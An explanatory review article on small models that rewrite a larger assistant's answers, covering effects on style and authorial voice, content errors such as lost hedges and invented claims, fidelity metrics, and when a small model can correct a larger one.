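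Pangram flagged at least 97% of the continuations from every post-trained Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as AI-written, so being small didn't help a model avoid detection. Chakravorty built all four rewriters on Qwen2.5 models. An unmodified Qwen2.5 model would probably replace some of the larger model's stylistic patterns with its own.

Fine-tuning can make this worse if the training examples come from another assistant. When Tadimeti and colleagues trained Phi Silica on GPT-5-Chat's rewrites, its score for tone rose from 4.10 to 4.52 out of 5, but its score for novelty and diversity fell from 3.59 to 2.92, below GPT-5-Chat's own 3.13. The team regards the fall as a sign of successful imitation, which is fair, since imitation was the goal. But a rewriter trained on a large assistant's output is a poor choice for someone who wants to avoid large assistants' style.

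The most detailed studies of how rewriting affects style use human text as input, so they give only indirect evidence about its effect on an assistant's style.

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured how rewriting by a model changes 13 features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the use of "I". Three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each rewrote 300 first-person stories under three different prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. With the basic prompt to improve the story, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction.

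On average, contractions fell by 31%, commas increased by 67% and words became 8.5% longer. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%, so the models added one of the best-known signs of AI writing to human work. The narrators also used fewer words like "because", more abstract nouns and more phrases like "looking back". In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same thing but is less urgent.

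Asking the models to "rewrite" the story without mentioning improvement made almost no difference. Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source by comparing patterns of letters and word length. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would match 0.3%.

Those rewriters were large, but a small local one can have a similar effect. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to rewrite blog posts and emails from before generative AI, then tested the results with LUAR, a program that recognises authors by their style. LUAR identified the right blogger, out of 50, for 81.5% of the original posts, but for only 15% after the small model had rewritten them "for clarity and professionalism". GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused drops nearly as large.

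In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified the author every time from eight original posts together, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, however many were combined. The test doesn't show whether a friend could identify the author, since a friend may notice things a program doesn't.

A rewriter removes more of the writer's voice when it is allowed to change more of the text. A conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, reduced LUAR's accuracy on the blog posts by only 15 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) describes a similar pattern in English by non-native writers. Grammar correction often leaves signs of the writer's first language in the choice of words and ideas, while fluency edits and paraphrasing remove more of them. This is a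 good argument for small edits if someone wants to sound like themselves.

Rewriting also makes different people's texts more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts, again written by people or at least published under their names. Part of the study followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts over several years. After ChatGPT's release, the texts in each collection became more uniform in complexity. This is only a correlation, and the abstracts had started to become more uniform before the release.

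A controlled experiment supports the link. Researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance of writing complexity, or how widely the texts spread around their average, fell by 21 to 50%, depending on the data and the model. However, Llama 3 made the abstracts slightly more varied, possibly by chance, when told only to improve syntax and grammar. These models are old, but van Nuenen found the same kind of convergence with models from 2026.

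Rewriting shifted the style towards that of older authors and Democrats. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their texts. The classifiers made more mistakes after rewriting, and they tended to mistake authors for members of these two groups.

In van Nuenen's study, the models changed transcripts of speech the most and written recollections, which were already fairly formal, the least. They removed contractions from the transcripts but added a few to the recollections. They seem to have pulled every text towards the same polished, moderately formal style. A larger model's raw output is probably close to that style already, so a general-purpose rewriter told only to improve it might change many words without changing the overall impression much. Nobody seems to have measured this. Moving the text further from that style probably takes a specific target,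 such as a style guide or samples of someone's writing.

### What people change by hand

People who edit AI drafts themselves have an advantage over any rewriter because they know how they want to sound, but they only partly succeed in making the drafts sound like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people working on texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they gave notes to OpenAI's o4-mini and edited its draft until it sounded right.

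The team compared styles using LUAR and found that editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing and away from the AI's. But the edited drafts were still more like AI text, and more like other people's edited drafts, than like the same person's unassisted writing. This comparison is somewhat harsh because people wrote the unassisted texts for different tasks, and a person's wedding speech may not sound much like their apology.

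The participants didn't notice the remaining gap. On average, they rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Perhaps they missed some AI habits, or perhaps LUAR detects features that people don't care about. Either way, a user's feeling that a rewriter has captured their voice is weak evidence that it has, though that feeling may be all the user wants. For such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants preferred editing an AI draft, 20 preferred writing alone and 3 would use the draft as it was.

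Some changes were ones a tell list would suggest, such as removing em dashes and adding contractions. Many were more personal. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another replaced "assistance" with "help". Someone cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added phrases that a rewriter would probably delete, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives". Some switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy.

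Unconventional punctuation and probable typos also brought the drafts closer to the writer's own style, but most rewriters are supposed to correct them. Chakravorty's method could in principle learn such habits, because its targets are the user's own paragraphs, but published scientific papers don't contain many.

Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, in one case changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". A local rewriter could not have made that correction without the writer's notes.

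### Would it be enough to ask the larger model to write plainly?

The alternative to a rewriter is to instruct the larger model directly, for example to "write plainly and avoid stock phrases". No published study seems to have given both options the same questions and had readers compare the results. Chakravorty names the lack of a prompt-only comparison as a limitation, but that comparison would have tested a prompted small rewriter, not an instructed larger model. Even comparisons of one prompt with another are scarce. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, covers nine papers that used more than one type of prompt to produce AI text, but none of them focused on how the language differed between prompts.

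Kannike's earlier experiment on the same 4-billion-parameter model comes closest. It combined a plain-style prompt with *steering* (adjusting the model's internal calculations while it writes). Together they lowered the tell score from 121 to about 15, close to the trained model's 12.5. It's unclear how much of that drop came from the prompt alone, and users of a commercial assistant can't steer it this way.

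Instructions to avoid a single tell can fail for reasons unrelated to their wording. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT Ditches The Em Dash*, users couldn't get ChatGPT to stop using em dashes until OpenAI changed it to respect that request.

The studies of human text tested a harder request, which was to preserve the writer's voice. In van Nuenen's experiment, asking the models to keep "the author's voice and emotional tone" reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, but most features still moved in the same direction. Malik and Awan found that most of the loss in LUAR's accuracy remained when they used their own voice-preserving prompt.

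Van Nuenen found that such instructions are better at reducing what a model adds than what it removes. They reduced the increases in emotional words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and small grammatical words like "the" and "of" by only 10 to 15%. If the same holds when a model writes its own answers, a request for plain writing has a fair chance of working, because the model mostly has to leave out stock openings, ornate words and dramatic contrasts. A request to write like a particular person is less likely to work, because it depends on habits that the model tends to remove.

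The pattern has exceptions. When given the voice-preserving prompt, Claude turned a simple story about messaging a stranger online into literary prose, with lines like "Something inside me shifted."

An instruction also takes almost no effort to try and adds no second model to wait for. The larger model has the question and can choose a plain phrase that still fits, while a small rewriter has to work out the intended meaning from the finished text. For someone bothered by only a few stock phrases, it makes sense to start with an instruction and add a rewriter if the phrases keep coming back.

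Even if the instruction works, one reason to prefer a rewriter is that the reader can recover anything it drops, as long as the software keeps the larger model's raw output. In the pipeline formula, an instruction is part of x, the larger model's input, so it can change what the answer contains as well as how it sounds. A model told to be brief and plain may leave out a qualification it would otherwise have included, and there will be no fuller version to recover it from.

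## What does rewriting do to the content?

A rewrite that introduces a false claim usually reads as smoothly as an accurate one, so it helps to know which mistakes to look for. Most of the examples in the table come from three studies. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) had three AI assistants edit student essays about self-driving cars. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) passed short texts through small models repeatedly. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reword scientific claims. The false news alert comes from the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, and the lost negation is invented.

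| Error | Before | After | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Four separate objections to self-driving cars | "the technology is imperfect" | GPT-5-mini |
| Invention | News about Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect | Mangione has shot himself | Apple's iPhone summaries |
| Altered number or name | A car worth £50,000 | A fine of $50,000 | Llama 3.1, after ten round trips through Thai |
| Lost negation | Side effects are not uncommon. | Side effects are uncommon. | (invented) |
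| Lost hedge | "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Claude Haiku |
| Added hedge | 30% | roughly 30% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Shifted stance | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Claude Haiku |

Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the hedge from a student's sentence and reversed its stance. The student thought the disadvantages were too great and that America was perhaps not ready. In the edited version, the benefits outweigh the disadvantages but America is not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. Both versions contain "do not outweigh", so a program that counted negations would not detect the change.

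An added hedge looks harmless, but "roughly 30%" is less precise than "30%" and harder to prove wrong.

Whether a rewriter is more likely to omit or add content seems to depend on the length of the text. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, found that they shortened texts by about 5 to 37% on average, but seemed to add details when the originals were very short. Some of what they cut may have been padding, but a long answer also has more content for a rewriter to leave out.

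Microsoft's team had human raters compare rewrites before it trained Phi Silica. Tadimeti and colleagues report that the raters accepted reordered sentences and substitute words, but marked a rewrite down heavily if it subtly changed a fact, changed what the writer seemed to intend, or drew a conclusion that the original didn't support.

### How often a small rewriter invents

The most direct figures on invented content come from chartreuse-verte's prose rewriters, small models that make a large model's text sound more human. Featherless' *chartreuse-verte/prose-rewriter-1.7b-v1.6* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the sentences from version 1.5 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model were unsupported, compared with 9.0% from version 1.6.

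A rate of 9% sounds low, but it applies to each sentence, and most answers have several. If every sentence has the same independent chance p of being unsupported, the chance that an answer of n sentences contains at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At the newer version's rate of 9% per sentence, about 61% of ten-sentence answers would contain at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61). At the older version's rate, 73% would. For twenty-sentence answers from the newer version, the figure would be 85%. To keep it below 5% for ten-sentence answers, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about 0.5% per sentence.

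The 61% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. A rewriter that misreads a paragraph may invent two sentences in a row, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If the ten sentences form five short paragraphs, and the rewriter invents either both sentences in a paragraph or neither, the share of answers with an invented sentence falls to 38%. A 9% average could mean anything from 9% of answers being entirely invented to 90% containing exactly one invented sentence. Nobody has counted the share in real answers, so the 61% only illustrates how quickly a small rate adds up.

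A developer can also lower the rate by making the rewriter edit less, because a sentence copied from the raw output can't be unsupported. Version 1.5 returned 4.8% of its test inputs unchanged, down from 12.6% for version 1.4, according to Featherless' *chartreuse-verte/prose-rewriter-1.7b-v1.5* (2026). For copying alone to explain the drop from 12.4% to 9.0%, version 1.6 would have to return around 31% of paragraphs unchanged. That seems unlikely, since Featherless says that version still removes the stock words and constructions of AI text. The improvement is probably real, though Featherless doesn't explain how the developer decided that a sentence was unsupported.

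A larger rewriter seems to help. Featherless' *chartreuse-verte/prose-rewriter-4b-v1.2* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model invented and copied less than its 1.7-billion counterpart, and Featherless' *chartreuse-verte/prose-rewriter-4b-v1.3* (2026) reports a further reduction in both. Neither gives a percentage. Featherless says the latest 4-billion version, 1.6, "invents less and truncates more" than its predecessor. A count of unsupported sentences doesn't include missing ones, yet for someone asking about a medicine, a missing warning can be worse than an added pleasantry.

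The models offer three modes: "match" keeps the length roughly the same, "inflate" cuts a padded paragraph, and "compress" expands a flattened one. The names describe the input, so a user who picks "compress" to save reading time gets a longer text, and the rewriter has to supply the extra material. Featherless strongly recommends "match" for ordinary use.

All of these models are for English fiction. The developer trained them on stories from sources such as Reddit's r/WritingPrompts and the fan-fiction site AO3, and Featherless advises against using them for technical documentation. An invented gesture or bit of weather does little harm in a story, but the same kind of invention could add a nonexistent deadline to an answer about tax. There seems to be no published rate for factual answers, and it could be higher or lower than 9%.

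In the model card for *dolus-v2-GGUF*, a 4-billion-parameter model that rewrites AI text, another developer, bingbangboom, calls the model experimental and tells users to verify the rewritten text every time.

### Instructions to change very little

Larger assistants also change content, even when told not to. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays arguing for or against self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after experts commented on them, which provided human revisions for comparison. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts with the same comments. The models' instructions ranged from improving the essay in general to correcting only its grammar.

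The researchers estimated how far the meaning moved by turning each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models moved them much farther and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. The shift was largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but Abdulhai and colleagues still found a worrying shift under the minimal and grammar-only instructions.

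Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so making an essay more formal would change its embedding even if every claim survived. The edited passages are better evidence of changes in content. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars, granted that both sides had valid points and concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5-mini's general revision reduced the objections to a remark about imperfect technology and presented the student's opinion as something that "a careful assessment shows". The paper describes changed conclusions as frequent but gives examples instead of a count.

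The grammar-only result is harder to interpret because some of the experts' comments concerned claims and evidence, so a model that was supposed to fix only the grammar was also given advice that went beyond it. The comments can't fully explain the result, though, because the models' shifts in emotional language were even larger without them.

When told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns, which is stronger evidence that they didn't follow the instruction. A local rewriter with a similar prompt may well change too much as well. Software that rejects any rewrite with too many changed words would enforce the limit more reliably than the prompt.

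The paper's most striking figure, a rise of nearly 70% in neutral essays, comes from a user study, not from those edits. In the study, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 used it heavily and 28 used it lightly or not at all. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing for the claim, arguing against it or neutral.

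The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would become about 51%. The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but the participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more inclined to let the chatbot write, and might have written neutral essays anyway. The heavy users also had the chatbot generate much of their text, whereas a rewriter starts from a finished answer.

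In the user study, the heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone. People may therefore keep using a rewriter even when they notice these losses.

### What one pass loses

A pipeline normally rewrites each answer once, but experiments on how errors accumulate repeat the step many times. Mohamed and colleagues used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) to translate texts of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, up to 100 times.

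In one news story, a lorry driver's load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After the story was translated into Thai and back twice, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten round trips, a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty, the story included an explosion, and the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

Thai was the hardest of the six languages, so the story is close to a worst case. FActScore measures accuracy by splitting a text into individual claims and calculating the share that a reference supports, in this case the original text. On news articles, Llama's score fell by an average of 0.018 per round trip through Thai but only 0.004 through French.

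In a smaller test, closer to what a rewriter does, Llama, Mistral and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English and were told to preserve the full meaning. The articles quickly became less similar to the originals, both in wording and overall. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 passes. Chains that combined all three models did worst.

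Dividing the total loss by the number of passes can badly understate the loss from the first pass. In the most complicated translation chains that Mohamed and colleagues tried, factual accuracy fell to 0.054 by the tenth pass and 0.04 by the hundredth, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten passes.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit a document and then reverse the edit. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merge the files again. The table shows how much of the document survived the first round trip, on a scale where 100 means the original was perfectly restored.

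| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | Loss in the first | Average loss per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.1 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 | 69.7 | 9.0 |

These numbers don't measure what a paraphrase loses, because reorganising a ledger is harder than rewording a paragraph, each round trip involves two edits, and the models had to ignore thousands of words of related but irrelevant material. But in all four rows the first round trip did more damage than the average one, and the weaker models lost far more. The errors were also severe but sparse, so they are hard to spot by reading a sample of the text.

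In the translation experiments, a stricter prompt and less randomness in word choice each preserved more of the content. At the lowest randomness setting, accuracy fell slightly over the first two round trips through French and then levelled off. Rewriting needs little variety, so that setting is a sensible default.

Training for longer does not reliably prevent changes to the content. Phi Silica's developers stopped after two passes through their training data because further passes brought little benefit and sometimes made the rewrites less faithful.

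### Apple's news summaries

The best-known failure of this kind involved Apple's notification summaries, which condense iPhone app alerts into a line or two. The software developer Willison (2024) understood that a 3-billion-parameter model on the phone wrote them. Human journalists, not a larger model, wrote the original headlines, but the setup was otherwise much like a local rewriter, since a small model reworded someone else's text and readers saw the new version first.

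In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple after a summary shown to some readers falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that other summaries under the BBC's logo said Luke Littler had won a world darts final that had not yet been played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. A New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested".

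The Netanyahu summary resembles a lost hedge, because it presents something that might happen as something that has happened. Headlines are so short that losing one word can change their meaning. The prose rewriters have a similar weakness with inputs of fewer than 15 words.

Apple didn't respond to the complaint until January 2025, when it promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this was inadequate, and later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. According to the BBC, Apple kept the summaries for other apps, with italics to set them apart.

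The news summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26 and then in the finished system, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* describes. Users now choose whether to turn them on, and those who do see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." They can also report a bad summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that news was the only category with a warning.

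A warning may make readers more careful without making the summary more accurate. Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* already reported strange news summaries from the test version.

### How to measure fidelity

The cheapest measure compares embeddings. If **u** is the embedding of the raw output and **v** that of the displayed text, their similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

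A rewrite can score 0.94 for similarity, where identical texts score 1, and still be missing a sentence. Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer's embedding is the sum of its ten sentence embeddings, which are equal in length and at right angles to one another. If the rewriter drops one sentence and copies the other nine, the similarity is 9 / (√10 × √9) = √0.9, or about 0.95. Sentences in a real answer share a subject, so the score would usually be higher. Chakravorty's rewriters averaged 0.93 for closeness to their input, and the smallest one left out whole remarks.

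*BERTScore*, one of the measures in the broken-telephone study, compares texts word by word. It gives each token an embedding that reflects its context, then finds the most similar token in the other text:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i\in y}\max_{j\in z}\cos(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{z}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{j\in z}\max_{i\in y}\cos(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)$$

R measures how well the displayed text z covers the raw output y, and P measures how well y accounts for z. The final score is usually F = 2PR / (P + R).

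Suppose a rewrite deletes the word "not" from a 100-token answer. If the closest remaining match for "not" scores 0.4 and every other token matches perfectly, R is 99.4 / 100, or 0.994. In practice the neighbouring tokens would match slightly less well, but the score would stay high. A faithful paraphrase in different words might get only 0.94. The measure would then rank the reversed claim above the accurate paraphrase, because it mostly detects changes in wording.

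NLI checks, which test whether one text follows from another, are better at catching reversals, especially when they compare one sentence at a time. In the Larkfield example, the check should flag the lost hedge, because "it may do better than a savings account" doesn't imply "it should beat a savings account". It should also flag the added sentence about moving the money later. The reverse check should catch the omission, since "about 4% last year" doesn't imply "4.2% after fees".

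Averaging the sentence scores can hide a false sentence. If nine sentences score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the mean is still about 0.90. A pipeline meant to catch a single false sentence should use the lowest score.

FActScore works on even smaller units, individual claims. It measures the share of claims in the displayed text that have support, so a rewriter could get a perfect score by keeping one supported claim and deleting the rest. Also checking the original's claims against the rewrite fixes this, but the judge model then has more claims to check.

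Question answering is another way to find specific losses. One model writes questions from the raw output, a second answers them from each version, and software compares the answers. For example, the answer to "How soon might you need the money for this to be a bad idea?" is "within twelve months" in the raw output but only "soon" in the displayed text. The method finds a change only if one of the questions covers it. Questions written from the raw output would probably miss the added line about moving the money later, so the first model also has to write some from the displayed text.

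General-purpose similarity measures can miss important changes in content. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of their 52 kinds of document. For recipes, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect. General-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores.

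An assistant's answers have no fixed format, but software can still extract the numbers, units, dates and names from the original and the rewrite and compare them directly. This would catch £50,000 turning into $50,000, but not Claude Haiku's swap of the perks and the drawbacks, which only a comparison of meaning could find.

An average over many rewrites can hide serious errors, just as an average over sentences can. Before its extra training, Phi Silica scored 4.75 out of 5 for preserving meaning, even though this version confused Alcoholics Anonymous with Al-Anon. Training raised the score to 4.92. A few serious errors among many good rewrites would produce a gap of about that size, 0.17 points.

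In the study of scientific claims, human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite preserved the meaning. Rewriting still affected the programs that checked the claims when the rewrites with added hedges were excluded.

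## When can a smaller model correct a larger one?

A perfectly faithful rewriter preserves the larger model's mistakes. To correct one, it has to depart from the raw output on purpose. It seems odd to leave that to the weaker model, because if the small model gave better answers, the user could have asked it in the first place.

A smaller model can still be a useful editor in three situations. First, it may have something the larger model lacks, such as thousands of worked examples of the task or a private document. For example, a rewriter that can read the user's calendar can correct a wrong meeting date even if it has little other knowledge. Second, checking an answer may be easier than writing one. Third, the larger model may have already done the difficult reasoning, leaving only mechanical work such as copying a change into a long file.

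None of these guarantees a gain, because an editor that fixes some answers usually spoils others.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the larger model gets a share e of its answers wrong. The editor fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. Editing makes the answers more accurate overall only if

$$e \times f > (1-e) \times b$$

An editor that fixes half of a larger model's mistakes and breaks only 3% of its correct answers can still make the output less accurate. If the larger model is wrong 5% of the time, 10,000 answers include 500 wrong ones and 9,500 correct ones. The editor fixes 250 of the wrong answers and breaks 285 of the correct ones. It does more harm than good because there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

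By this rule, editing helps only if the larger model's accuracy is below f / (f + b), which is 94.3% for this editor. If f and b stay constant, repeated editing moves the accuracy towards that figure, whether it starts above or below. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes a similar limit, and reports that a small Llama 3 model's accuracy on maths problems fell to it when the model was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?"

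Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives an equivalent formula and counts the answers that models fix and break when they revise their own work. The arithmetic is the same when a second model does the revising. The table shows results for two of the models on 1,319 school maths problems.

| Model | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
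| Llama 3.1 8B | 230 | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 44 of 230 (19%) | 567 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,220 | 27 of 99 (27%) | 31 of 1,220 (2.5%) | 1,216 |

Llama changed almost a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 percentage points, because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Phi changed only 2.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones and ended up slightly worse. That difference of four answers could easily be due to chance, and a limit on reasoning length cut off about half of Phi's first attempts. Even so, Phi's score would have dropped sharply if it had spoiled correct answers at Llama's rate.

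The rule treats fixing a wrong answer and breaking a correct one as equally important. Zhang also gives a version that gives more weight to broken answers. If breaking a correct answer counts as twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, the editor in the example gains 2.5 points and loses 5.7.

A rewriter that changes only the style has an f close to zero, since it isn't meant to correct mistakes. It may be worth using for other reasons, but every correct answer it makes wrong lowers the pipeline's accuracy below that of the larger model alone.

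### A small model with task data

LMCor, from Google, is the best-known early demonstration of a small corrector. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained this 250-million-parameter model to improve the output of PaLM, which had 62 billion parameters. For each input, PaLM wrote five candidate answers. LMCor received the input and all five candidates, and learned to choose the best one, combine good parts of several and make its own edits. In one grammar example, it started from the first candidate, took "American" from the second and "the Nobel" from the third.

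The team tested LMCor on four tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure agreement with text that people wrote or corrected. The last column shows scores for a model of the same size that was trained on the same examples but was never given the larger model's candidates.

| Task | Measure | Larger model alone | Larger model with LMCor | Small model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | F0.5 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
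| Describing a restaurant from a list of facts | ROUGE-L | 45.6 | 53.4 | 52.8 |
| Summarising a news article in one sentence | ROUGE-L | 22.4 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| Translating English into German | BLEU | 17.3 | 25.2 | 23.3 |

LMCor beat the larger model on all four tasks, but the last column shows that on restaurant descriptions and news summaries, the small model did about as well without the larger model's help, so most of the gain there came from the training examples. The grammar task is the clearest case of the two models doing better together than either did alone. The translation result is little evidence of whether a small model can correct very large models, because the larger model there, XGLM, had only 2.9 billion parameters.

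LMCor's training sets contained between 35,000 and 204,000 examples. When trained on 1,000 grammar examples, LMCor did worse than PaLM alone, and it needed about 10,000 to match PaLM. Few people have 10,000 corrected answers to the kinds of questions they ask an assistant.

The method also seems to work less well on stronger models. Vernikos and colleagues applied their grammar corrector, trained on candidates from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, to two other sizes of the model. It raised the 8-billion version's score from 48.6 to 61.9 but lowered the 540-billion version's from 65.4 to 65.2. When the corrector was given only one candidate from the largest model, as most rewriters are, the score fell to 63.6. Retraining on the largest model's candidates might have helped, but the team didn't report trying it for grammar.

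Today's assistants are much stronger than any version of PaLM, and chat has no fixed task or single reference answer. LMCor's scores depend partly on how closely the wording resembles the reference, and a model can learn that wording from the data set without becoming more accurate. The team did no human evaluation. Ji and colleagues' Aligner, a small model trained to correct an assistant's answers, is closer to chat, though its aims include safety as well as truthfulness.

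### Leaving the mechanical work to the small model

Programming work can be divided more cleanly between a large and a small model. A typical software update changes only about 15% of the code, but a model that rewrites the whole file must also reproduce the other 85%. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a large model write only a sketch of the change and a small model merge the sketch into the original file.

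They trained small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family on 118,280 examples of this merging task, then tested them on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within two attempts, with an error report provided before the second. The sketches came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, which solved 67.6% when it edited the files itself.

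| Small model's parameters | Small model alone | Merging sketches, before training | Merging sketches, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.6 | 26.2 | 58.7 |
| 3 billion | 4.0 | 41.3 | 65.8 |
| 7 billion | 4.9 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| 14 billion | 8.9 | 66.7 | 75.1 |

The 14-billion-parameter model solved fewer than one problem in ten by itself, but with DeepSeek-R1's sketches it beat DeepSeek-R1 by 7.5 points, or 17 problems. Pairing the models also cut total time by 13% and cost by 19%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the large model makes better decisions when it doesn't also have to copy thousands of lines.

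The lead over direct editing isn't consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the sketches, none of the five small models matched its direct score of 56.0%, and the largest reached 54.2%. On another benchmark, with detailed instructions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.4% both with and without the 14-billion-parameter model. Three other large models gained between 1.8 and 4 points on Aider Polyglot when paired with the 14-billion-parameter model.

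Model size mattered even for this supposedly simple job. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model deleted two functions that the sketch hadn't mentioned. The trained system still made changes outside the sketch, at a rate of 5.2%, and left out 2.1% of the changes it specified.

This result supports using a small model where the larger one has already determined the content, as when SLOT turned free text into JSON. It doesn't show that a small model can find errors in a larger model's reasoning, because the small model never determines what the code should do.

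Mechanical repairs can also look like better reasoning. Grading software may mark a correct maths answer wrong because it can't read the format, then mark it right once a second pass fixes the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these format fixes from real changes of answer when small and mid-sized models revised their own work, and found that format accounted for almost all of the change in accuracy. Such repairs help a program that needs a fixed format, but not a person who could already read the answer.

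### Checking can be easier than writing

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number is hard, but checking a proposed pair is easy because it only requires multiplying them. If an assistant's answers were also easier to check than to produce, a small model could catch mistakes it would have made itself.

Small models can be good at checking a larger model's answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the verdicts of many imperfect checkers and trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined verdicts. The small model kept 98.2% of the combined system's performance at judging answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including answers to graduate-level science questions. However, it had 100 answers to each question to compare. A rewriter usually has only one, and if that answer is probably wrong,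 the rewriter still has to find the right one.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested how well 15 models checked one another's answers to maths, general knowledge and logic problems. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, so using a small model to check answers instead of writing them doesn't avoid its limitations. Checkers also caught a smaller share of the mistakes that stronger models made. When the answers came from a strong model, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a checker than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, because neither helped much.

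### Deciding whether to edit

Machine translation has long used *automatic post-editing*, in which one model corrects another's translation. As translations have improved, it has become harder to know which ones to leave alone.

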